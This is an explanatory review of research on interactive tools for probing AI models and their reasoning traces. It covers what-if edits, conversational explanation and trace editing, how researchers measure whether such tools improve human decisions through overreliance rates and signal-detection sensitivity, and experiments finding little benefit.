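# Do Tools for Probing a Model's Reasoning Improve Human Decisions?

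## What probing tools are and how they reach a decision

A probing tool is an interface that lets a person act on a computer model, or on the model's written reasoning, and see a response. Some let the user change the facts that go into the model. Others let the user ask questions about an answer, follow the reasoning step by step, or rewrite the reasoning before the answer appears. Probing tools belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make how models work understandable to people. Engineers use them to look for bugs, and other people use them when making decisions with a model's help, such as whether to grant a loan.

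A what-if edit is a change to an input that lets the user see how a model's output changes. For example, a loan officer sees a model's recommendation to refuse an applicant who earns $38,000 a year. She changes the income to $48,000 and runs the model again, and the recommendation flips to approval. She now knows that another $10,000 of stated income is enough to change the recommendation if the applicant's other details stay the same. She does not know whether a smaller debt would have done the same, or how the model treats incomes she did not try. She has also learned very little about whether the applicant would repay, which is what the bank employs her to judge. The flip suggests at most that the case was close, and her edit could have produced the same flip even if the original refusal was a mistake.

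Several terms help to keep these matters apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | What the model returns for a given input | "Refuse" |
| Fixed explanation | An explanation that appears once, in one form, and that the user cannot question or change | A line under the recommendation: "Main reason: high debt" |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input saying how much it contributed to a particular output | Debt −0.30, income −0.12, years in current job +0.05 |
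| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input, found by an algorithm, that would have produced a different output | "With $4,000 less debt, the recommendation would have been approval" |
| Reasoning trace | The step-by-step text a language model writes before its final answer; another name is chain of thought | "Debts come to 45% of income. The bank's limit is 40%. Therefore..." |
| Plausible | Said of an explanation that seems reasonable to the person reading it | The officer worries about debt too, so "high debt" sounds right to her |
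| Faithful | Said of an explanation that describes what actually produced the output | "High debt" is faithful if the debt figure drove the score, and unfaithful if the postcode did |
| Correct | Said of an output that matches the facts, whatever explanation comes with it | The refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted |

An explanation can be plausible, faithful or correct without being all three. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) retells a medical example. Researchers had trained a model to predict a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, using a type of model simple enough for a reader to see each factor's contribution on a graph. One graph showed asthma lowering the risk. The graph was faithful to the model, but any physician would have found it implausible because asthma is a lung disease. The model was highly accurate on its test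 data, probably because patients with asthma tend to get prompt and aggressive treatment. It would have dramatically underestimated the danger for an asthmatic who had not had that treatment. The odd graph made the researchers suspicious, but they had to go back to the data to find out what was wrong.

Most models cannot be read so directly. A complete trace of a large neural network's computation would be far too complex to follow, and Weld and Bansal argue that any simplification loses some faithfulness. LIME, a well-known feature attribution method, makes this trade-off. It generates many cases similar to the one in question, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the nearest cases. This simple model, which serves as the explanation, may describe the original model's behaviour well for applicants similar to the one in question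 but badly for others.

### Four kinds of probing

The loan officer's method, changing an input and watching the output, is the oldest and simplest way to probe a model. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that does this for any model whose inputs and outputs it can access, without examining the model's internals. The user picks a case, edits a value, and sees the new score beside the old one. The tool can also find the most similar person who did get the loan. It measures similarity by adding up the differences between two cases, feature by feature, and divides each numerical difference by the feature's standard deviation so that amounts in dollars do not outweigh amounts in years. The person it finds is a real case from the data, whereas other methods compute an artificial one. The tool's designers at Google first had journalists and activists in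 mind, among others, but found that anyone who needs a trained model and a dataset to get started is likely to be fairly technical. A current related tool, *ReasonX* (2026), lets users add and withdraw constraints on the explanation. For example, an officer might rule out any answer that requires the applicant to be younger.

A user can also type questions in ordinary language. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system in which a language model translates each question into a short program. In the paper's sample conversation about a model that predicts diabetes, a user asks about patients over 30 and what would happen if their body mass index rose by 10. The program selects those patients and runs the prediction before and after raising the index. The share with predicted diabetes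 goes from 53.2% to 69.9%. The language model only translates the question, and the figures come from running the diabetes model. A chatbot that answers "why did you recommend that?" may be generating text without running any such computation.

If the model is a language model, users may be able to step through its reasoning trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag for traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. The system splits a trace into sentences, labels what each one does (recalling a fact, computing, checking earlier work) and links each checkable sentence to the earlier ones it depends on. It compares factual claims with web sources and checks logical steps with a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The user sees suspect steps on a diagram and can trace each one back to its premises or forward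 to the conclusions that depend on it. Other designs focus on layout. *ReTrace* (2025) groups the steps into phases, from defining the problem to the final answer, while Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, present the same reasoning as highlighted segments, as something like computer code, or as a graph.

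However, the user may be stepping through a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself. When Chen and colleagues surveyed seven providers in March 2026, the interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary that the provider controlled, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

Some tools also let the user edit the reasoning before the model gives its final answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that displays the reasoning as a growing tree of topics. For a question about where to travel over spring break, one branch may cover beaches, with a smaller branch for quiet beaches. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any part of the tree, and Hippo pauses when it needs clarification. It then writes its answer from the edited tree. *Vis-CoT* (2025) offers similar operations on a graph,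 where the user can flag a step, remove it or attach a new one. *Co-CoT* (2025) works in a text chat, where the model lists numbered steps and gives the user a chance to revise them before it concludes. With all of these tools, the user helps produce the answer. If an officer deletes a step and gets a new recommendation, her agreement with it is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

This sorting is based on what the user acts on. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 empirical studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques by their role in the process of explaining. Roughly, the user selects what to look at, changes something, or holds an exchange. A technique's category in one scheme doesn't determine its category in the other. For example, the TalkToModel question about body mass index takes the form of a dialogue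 but changes an input. A user can also change the explanation without changing the case. In the interface from *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), people set how heavily each feature counts in the search for counterfactuals, or exclude a feature altogether.

### From probe to decision

A probe of any kind affects a decision only through the person making the decision. The officer chooses a probe, the system responds, she interprets the response, and she accepts or overrides the recommendation. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

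A user may choose a probe that cannot expose the error. If an applicant's file still lists a debt that he paid off last year, trying different incomes will not reveal the mistake. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that users may need a hypothesis worth testing to use such controls productively, and a newcomer may have none. In Weld and Bansal's example, a user sees a classifier label a picture as a fish, suspects that it is responding to the background, and resubmits the picture with the background removed. If the suspicion is right, the label will probably change.

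The system may answer a question the user did not ask. TalkToModel restricts its language model to commands that the program can run, but a valid command can still misrepresent the question. In the sample conversation, the replies restate the group of people and the change they cover, so an attentive user can catch the mistake, but a hurried one may accept a precise figure about the wrong applicants.

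Users can misinterpret a probing tool's response even when it is accurate. Wexler and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They took someone whom the network had placed below that threshold and raised the entry for capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000. The score for the higher class rose from 0.336 to 0.991. However, the most similar person whom the network had placed above the threshold reported capital gains of zero. That person was also slightly younger and worked longer hours, but a plot of the score over the whole range of capital gains showed that the zero mattered too. The network had learned to treat a small gain as a sign of low income, but did not treat zero, the entry for 90% of the people in the data, the same way. A user who stopped after the first edit could have wrongly concluded that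 larger capital gains always mean a higher score.

She then has to decide whether to accept the model's refusal. Accepting a wrong refusal is overreliance, and overriding a correct one because the model's reason seemed strange is underreliance. Understanding the model better does not by itself prevent either mistake, because she still needs a reason to think this particular output is right or wrong.

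### The hope and the doubt

People wanted to question a machine's advice long before modern machine learning. MYCIN, an early medical program that used hand-written rules about infections and antibiotics, accepted questions such as "Why didn't you conclude Y?", as Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recount in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*. It answered from a record of the rules it had applied. It could cite a rule that an infection in a patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley may be fungal, but it had no information about why living there should matter. In 1988 the computer scientists Moore and Swartout argued that playing back a chain of rules is not explaining. They held that an explainer has to take account of what the listener knows and wants, and try again when the first attempt fails.

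Psychology and philosophy give a reason to think that people may need more than a fixed explanation. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and they often don't name the alternative. Weld and Bansal give the example of a program that identifies a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. "Because it is blue" helps someone who wonders why the program didn't see a chickadee, but not someone who wonders why it didn't see a pair of denim trousers. The designer of a fixed explanation has to guess which alternative the user has in mind, while in a conversation the user can name it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that explanation depends on shared assumptions, and that the two sides may need several rounds to find out which ones they share. Liu, Lai and Tan describe a fixed explanation as a one-way conversation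 in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). On this view, letting people edit the inputs makes the conversation two-way.

Another argument for probing tools is that they help people learn. People learn by forming a guess and testing it, the reasoning goes, so an officer who predicts what an edit will do and then sees the result should remember and understand more than one who reads a list of reasons. Mueller and colleagues describe explanation as exploration. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge that working the controls takes attention away from the case.

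The more serious doubt is that a responsive tool may persuade people without informing them, since a system built to convince could be very good at conversation. Truth is only part of what makes an explanation satisfying. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger's explosion. A faulty seal is a better explanation than the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the oxygen was certainly there and the seal was only a likely cause, because everybody takes the oxygen for granted. That preference is harmless, but Miller also reports the theory that people more readily accept explanations that fit what they already believe, and a designer can do damage by exploiting this. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation should convince people to accept the computer's conclusion or educate them about what is most likely true.

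Their own remedy for simplified explanations is to let users explore further detail until they are satisfied with their understanding. Whether this works depends on what satisfies them. A loan officer who believes that income decides these cases will probably try changing income first, and if the recommendation changes as she expected, she has little reason to try anything else. This is only a plausibility check, because she has tested whether the response fits her expectations. To validate the recommendation, she would need a check that a wrong recommendation would be likely to fail, such as comparing the debt in the file with the lender's own records.

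## How to tell whether decisions improved

To test whether a tool improves decisions, researchers give people cases with known outcomes, score their decisions, and compare the scores of those who used the tool with the scores of those who didn't. For a bank, better decisions mean that a loan officer approves more of the applicants who will repay and fewer of those who will default. If her what-if edit came out as she expected, she will probably say the tool helped, whether or not her decisions improved.

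### Why ratings are not enough

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured whether people followed a model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. Twenty of the papers also asked people to rate things such as how much they trusted the system, how useful it was or how well they thought they understood its advice. The review points out that how much people trust a system can differ from how much they use it. One person may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, and another may distrust it but have to use it anyway. Their trust or distrust doesn't show whether they followed the system in the right cases.

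Explanations can affect trust and accuracy differently, according to two studies summarized in Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) asked visitors at a public art festival to judge whether mushrooms were edible. Visitors who saw explanations did better than those who saw only the model's output, but they did not trust the system more. Ma and colleagues (2024) compared four feature attribution methods and found that explanations raised trust and perceived fairness, while their effect on accuracy depended on the method. An organization that chooses software by trust ratings might therefore reject explanations that improve decisions.

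People's ratings of their own understanding have the same weakness. Some researchers instead test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. This is stronger evidence than a rating, but a person could predict all of a model's mistakes without recognising them as mistakes. Haag excluded 15 articles that used this kind of test. Confidence ratings don't show that decisions improved either, because confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same.

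### What to compare with what

A full experiment would score decisions on the same cases under five conditions: a person alone, the model alone, a person who sees only the model's output, a person who also sees a fixed explanation, and a person with a probing tool.

Comparing people who have a probing tool with people who have no help is a poor test of probing, because the model's recommendation alone may account for most of the difference. Giving the second group the recommendation too controls for its effect. Giving them a fixed explanation as well tests whether probing the model adds anything to reading about it. Even then, an officer who makes five edits spends longer on the application than one who reads a sentence, and the extra time might explain the benefit. An experimenter can check this by recording the time or giving both groups the same amount.

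If the same people try several kinds of support in turn, what they learn from the first may carry over to the next. Haag therefore included only experiments that gave each kind of support to a different group of people.

Comparing the person's score with the model's own shows whether the person adds anything. If an officer with a probing tool gets 77 decisions in 100 right and the model alone gets 80, the bank would have made fewer mistakes by following the model every time. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either alone, which is a stricter test than whether the person improved. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), citing 2024 work by Vaccaro and colleagues, says that advice from a model tends to improve people's decisions, but that it is still largely unknown when the combination will beat both the person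 and the model. The paper adds that there are other reasons to keep a person in charge, since an expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable.

### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Measuring it requires a record of the truth that does not come from the model. In a colonoscopy experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the record was a laboratory's examination of the tissue. Such a record is harder to get for loans, because applicants whom the bank refuses never have the chance to repay. Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. Berger and colleagues also reanalysed a dataset in which a language model checked news headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. The original researchers counted "unsure"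 as wrong, which gave the model an accuracy of 52%.

Accuracy does not show which kind of mistake people make. For that, researchers calculate two rates:

- The overreliance rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person accepts.
- The underreliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects.

Studies need to report rates of both overreliance and underreliance, because people can eliminate overreliance by rejecting everything the model outputs. Two other common measures, how often people agree with the model and how often they change their minds after seeing its output, don't depend on whether the output was right. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 papers measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

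These rates still leave out what the person would have done without the model. Suppose an officer has already decided to refuse an applicant who would have repaid, and then sees that the model also recommends refusal. Her final decision counts as overreliance, although the model did not change it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first decision agrees with the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that when a decision turns out wrong, it matters ethically whether the model led to the mistake or the person would have been unable to get it right anyway.

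Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, developed a measure that deals with this problem, building on *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022). The person decides once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The measure then uses only cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right, and it consists of two ratios:

**Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the person switches to the model's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the model right

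**Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the person keeps her own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the model wrong

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always defers to the model scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who never defers scores the reverse.

Berger and colleagues calculated equivalent rates across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. When the model disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. People mostly stuck to their first decision whether or not the model was right, so they rejected most of its bad advice but also much of its good advice.

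The two-step procedure may not reflect ordinary work, where an officer might see the recommendation as soon as she opens the file. Asking her to decide first may make her think harder, or make her more reluctant to change her mind. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind, so much of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who had already given an answer. If an experiment has no first decisions, researchers can estimate the rates by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not, as Berger and colleagues did for some of their datasets. This method shows how much the advice changed a group's decisions, but not which individuals changed their minds.

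### Sensitivity and response bias

A probing tool may help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it may just make them more willing to accept whatever the model recommends. Both effects can change accuracy, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of thing apart, measures the first effect (sensitivity) separately from the second (response bias).

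The calculation starts from two rates. H, the hit rate, is the share of the model's right outputs that the person accepts. F, the false alarm rate, is the share of its wrong outputs that she accepts. F is therefore the overreliance rate, and 1 − H is the underreliance rate. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

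**Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**Response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2**

If a person accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, d′ is zero, whatever that rate is. Someone who accepts 84% of right outputs and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of zero. c is negative when the person leans towards accepting outputs and positive when they lean towards rejecting them. The formulas assume that the person's impressions of right outputs vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. d′ and c describe a pattern over many cases, while the likelihood ratio measures the strength of a single check.

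H and F can cover all cases or only those in which the person first disagreed with the model, and the choice affects what d′ means. Over all cases, d′ measures how well a person's final decisions separate right recommendations from wrong ones, whatever the reason. An officer who knows her job can have a high d′ while ignoring the model completely, because her own right decisions will match its right outputs and differ from its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues use only the cases of initial disagreement, which measures how well people respond to advice that contradicts them. With two possible answers, their H is the same as relative AI reliance, and their F is 100% minus relative self-reliance. Their average rates, 34% and 20%, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A person with the same d′ but no bias would accept about 58% of right opposing advice and 42% of wrong opposing advice,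 which is not much better than chance.

People sometimes make better decisions simply by accepting a model's advice more often. In one of the ten datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time on their own, while the model was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have done much better by taking more of the advice, even if they got no better at judging it. When a model is less accurate than its user, accepting more of its advice makes decisions worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. It divides their shortfall into a part due to following the model too often or too seldom and a part due to failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't. More training in when to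 trust a model might reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires better information or a better way of using it.

### An example with 100 loan applications

In this invented example, a model recommends approval or refusal for 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. Two officers first decide without it, and both get the same 70 right. The first officer then sees only the model's recommendations, while the second sees them and can also make what-if edits. Neither changes her decision when the model agrees with her.

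| First decision and model's output | Cases | Right in the end: bare output | Right in the end: probing tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Officer wrong, model right | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Officer right, model wrong | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **All cases** | **100** | **76** | **77** |

The officer with the probing tool gets one more decision right. The other measures show how she got there.

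| Measure | Bare output | Probing tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the model | 72 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Overreliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Underreliance | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 24 (33%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Sensitivity (d′), all cases | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Response bias (c), all cases | −0.29 | −0.98 |

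The second officer accepts more of the model's recommendations, both right and wrong. This might happen if she uses her edits only as plausibility checks, which both kinds can pass. Deferring to the model gains her eight right decisions when it is right and loses her seven when it is wrong. Measured only on cases of initial disagreement, her sensitivity is almost zero (0.06, against 0.64 for the first officer). Both officers make more right decisions than the 70 they made alone, but fewer than the model's 80, so neither achieves complementary performance.

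The second officer's small gain depends on the model being accurate. When there are only two possible answers and p is the share of the model's outputs that are right, accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F). Suppose the bank starts lending to a new group of customers, for whom the model is right only 60% of the time, and both officers keep accepting right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. The first officer's accuracy falls from 76% to 72%, and the second's falls from 77% to 64%. At those rates, the probing tool makes decisions worse whenever the model's accuracy is below about 78%. An experiment that reported only accuracy and agreement with the original model would not have revealed this.

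A real experiment would need more cases than this to measure sensitivity well, because the overreliance figures here come from only 20 wrong outputs. A model that is right 95% of the time would produce only five wrong outputs in every 100 cases, so it is harder to find out whether people can catch the mistakes of a more accurate model. The value of z is not finite at 0% or 100%, so researchers have to adjust the rates or pool cases when someone accepts all or none of the wrong outputs.

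### The benchmark for probing tools

If fixed explanations already improved decisions a lot, a probing tool would have to do very well to justify the extra effort. Haag estimated the effect of fixed explanations by combining the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. The estimate is a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy typically varies from person to person.

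| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output with explanation against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Output with explanation against bare output | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were ten percentage points, a difference of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions in every 100, and a difference of 0.09 would mean about one more. The first comparison covers about 4,589 participants and the second 7,706. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting one figure from the other only approximates the value of advice without an explanation. But most of the benefit of explained advice evidently comes from the advice itself.

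Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or selective reporting of results. The advantage for explanations was largest in the four studies with a high risk of bias, averaging 0.28. Without them, the overall effect drops to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. In the studies with a low risk, it is 0.05, also not significant. These results are compatible with either no effect or a small benefit.

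Earlier analyses with fewer studies came to much the same conclusion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no effect of explanations over bare predictions in nine articles. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) covered 14 papers and also found an effect of 0.09, though with so few studies the result was not significant. The estimate for counterfactual explanations was 0.17 in the 2024 analysis and −0.02 in the 2026 one, and neither differs significantly from zero. The 2026 figure also includes a related type of explanation, which identifies changes that would leave the output the same. The 2026 estimate for feature attributions was 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant, so the analysis gives no good reason to prefer one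 type to another.

All the studies in the 2026 analysis involved classification, in which people choose between set answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. The results may not apply to estimating a quantity or judging a long piece of text. Haag also left out experiments that showed explanations only after the task, so the analysis cannot show whether explanations help people learn for later tasks. Some people in the comparison group saw the model's confidence, not just its prediction.

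The analysis contains almost no evidence about probing tools. Going by Haag's descriptions of the 27 articles, only the 2021 study by Liu, Lai and Tan tested an interactive explanation. Its participants could change a case and see how the prediction and the feature attributions changed. The analysis includes this study only in the comparison with no support at all, so the figure of 0.09 is a result about fixed explanations. A probing tool that did no better would be hard to justify, given the extra effort it takes to use.

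One reason for the shortage is that many studies of explanations never measure decisions. Haag's database search specifically targeted experiments and user studies. Of the 221 articles from that search that Haag read in full, 27 had no user study and another 83 did not measure how well people performed the task. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to their 22 papers, 20 of which tested novices rather than experts. They list users' ability to change or contest a model's advice among the topics that reliance research has neglected.

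Results from Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations do not reliably improve sensitivity either. They examined 16 experimental conditions in which people saw explanations or other added information, such as the model's accuracy, and found no clear pattern of higher sensitivity or greater readiness to accept advice. They also tested another way to use people's time. A person and the model decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and did better than 11 of the 16 conditions. It did worse than three, all from the hotel review experiment, in which a second person was little better than chance. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A bank with several minutes to probe the model on every application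 could consider using some of that time for a second opinion instead.

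## Changing the inputs and watching the prediction

In a what-if edit, the user replaces the recorded facts about a case, x, with an altered set, x′, and compares the model's outputs, f(x) and f(x′). The difference describes how the model behaves near x. Designers have built many interfaces for this, and *PRAXA* (2025) draws on 141 publications for its general grammar of what-if analysis. Far fewer experiments test whether these interfaces improve decisions.

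### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability p that an applicant will repay from two facts:

**z = −4 + 0.05 × income in thousands of dollars + 2 × good credit history**

**p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))**

Good credit history counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The first formula adds up points for and against the applicant, and the second turns the total into a probability. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the model recommends approval at 0.5 or above. The officer's file lists an income of $50,000 and a good credit history, and she tries three edits.

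| Income | Good credit history | z | p | Recommendation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| $50,000 (as recorded) | Yes (as recorded) | 0.5 | 0.62 | Approve |
| $50,000 | No | −1.5 | 0.18 | Refuse |
| $30,000 | Yes | −0.5 | 0.38 | Refuse |
| $60,000 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.73 | Approve |

Every response looks sensible, and more edits would not produce an odd one, because a higher income or a good history always raises the score in this formula. But suppose the applicant changed jobs in the spring and now earns $30,000. Given the correct income, the model would have recommended refusal. The officer saw the score for that income, 0.38, but without a recent payslip she had no reason to think it applied to the real applicant.

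Even if the records are correct and the model's probabilities are accurate, about 38 in every 100 applicants with a score of 0.62 will default. Editing the inputs cannot show her whether this applicant is one of them.

How much the prediction changes also depends on the applicant's starting values. An extra $10,000 of income raises this applicant's probability by 11 percentage points. For someone with a good history who already earns $100,000, the same increase adds less than two points, because the probability is already 0.95. An officer who tried only the second edit might conclude that the model hardly uses income.

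### What single edits miss

Changing one input at a time can hide the effect of changing two. For example, the model gives a probability of 0.92 for an applicant who earns $90,000 and has a good credit history. The officer removes the good history, and the model still recommends approval, at 0.62. She puts it back and cuts the income to $50,000 instead, with the same result. If her tool shows only recommendations, she may think neither input matters much. But if she makes both changes, the probability drops to 0.18 and the model recommends refusal.

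More complex models add interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, income might affect the prediction only if the applicant has held the job for at least a year. Finding such rules by hand is slow because seven inputs make 21 pairs, and each pair can take many combinations of values.

An edit can also produce a case unlike any the model learned from. If the officer changes an applicant's age from 50 to 22 but forgets to change the 25 years in his current job, the model will still return an ordinary-looking score, even though no real borrower could have that combination.

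Perhaps the easiest mistake is to read a change in the prediction as an effect in the world. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Causal researchers want to know how a person's outcome would differ with and without some intervention. They can never observe both outcomes for the same person, so they usually estimate averages over groups. A counterfactual explanation compares two outputs of one model, which anyone with access to the model can compute. However, those outputs reflect correlations in the training data, which may not match the actual causes. For example, if people with landlines repay more often because they tend to have lived at one address for years, a model may give applicants with landlines higher scores. Installing one would then raise an applicant's score without making them any more likely to repay. Shmueli and colleagues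 point out that people can be advised to make changes that achieve nothing when the advice is based on such models.

### An experiment with a what-if console

The most thorough test of what-if edits in decision-making is the 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used three datasets. With the dataset they call ICPSR, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. With COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. With BIOS, they read a short online biography and guessed whether its subject was a physician, surgeon, psychologist, teacher or professor.

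The models were deliberately simple and added up a weight for each feature or word, much as the loan formula does. The researchers trained them on only part of the data, such as defendants aged 25 or over, then tested them on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of case. They expected people to be better at catching the models' mistakes on the unfamiliar cases. The percentages below show how often people and models were right without each other's help.

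| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The fixed explanation showed the model's prediction and coloured the important features according to which way they pushed the prediction. The interactive version added a console where people could use sliders and menus to change a defendant's details, such as age, race or prior arrests, and see whether the prediction changed. For biographies, they could click on a word to delete it. The console also listed the weight of every feature.

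Each participant went through a few training examples, then made 20 predictions, half of them on unfamiliar cases. The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups. One group had no help in either phase. Two groups trained with fixed explanations, then one predicted with no help and the other with fixed explanations. Three groups trained with the console, then one predicted with no help, one with fixed explanations and one with the console. For each dataset, the researchers recruited 1,296 participants online, 216 per group.

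The console did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. In the two tasks about defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, including those with and without the model's predictions. In BIOS, people were more accurate when they could see the predictions while deciding, but the console brought no significant gain over the fixed explanations. On familiar cases, every group in every task was less accurate than the model alone.

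The console did not reduce overreliance either. In ICPSR, people who had the console in both phases overrelied on the model the most, though not significantly more than those who had fixed explanations in both. On familiar cases, this console group agreed with the model's wrong predictions significantly more often than with its right ones, so their sensitivity was below zero. Other groups showed the same tendency in the tasks about defendants, which suggests that people and models often made the same mistakes.

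In both tasks about defendants, people who had the console in both phases were nevertheless significantly more likely to say that the help they got while predicting was useful than people who had fixed explanations in both. In BIOS, there was no significant difference. People in the conditions that included the console spent about 12 minutes on the experiment, compared with 7 for the others.

Liu and colleagues also asked people which three features had most influenced their predictions about defendants. In ICPSR, people who had used the console chose age and the type of offence more often than those who had seen only fixed explanations. They less often chose prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. In COMPAS, console users more often chose race and sex. The researchers worry that the console may have reinforced people's biases, perhaps because users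 try the features they already have ideas about. They call this part of the study exploratory and note that race was correlated with the outcome in COMPAS. The finding also relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

The researchers chose a sample size that gave them a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect, so too small a sample is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement. But the tasks about defendants left little room for improvement. People guessed right about 60% of the time, and on unfamiliar cases the models did only slightly better than chance. BIOS is a better test in this respect, because on familiar cases the model was 20 points more accurate than people working alone. The console may also have been less useful because the models were simple. Colours already showed which way each feature pushed the prediction, and there were no interactions between features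 for an edit to reveal. The participants were also not judges, and a professional might know better which edits to try.

Before the main experiment, fifteen students tested an early version of the console while thinking aloud. Some ignored it unless prompted, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it in the first few examples to find where the model's prediction changed, and then felt no further need for it. The researchers then added a video showing an example of its use and a reminder to use it.

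The students also tended to reject predictions when the model's reasons contradicted their intuitions. One objected that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release. The researchers suggest that defendants facing serious consequences may behave more carefully. Changing the offence on the console could show that the model used this pattern, but not whether the pattern was sound.

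### Understanding the model without making decisions

What-if edits have helped more when researchers tested people's understanding of the model instead of their decisions. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed 199 people an algorithm that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change an applicant's test scores, grades and other attributes and watch the decision update. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered.

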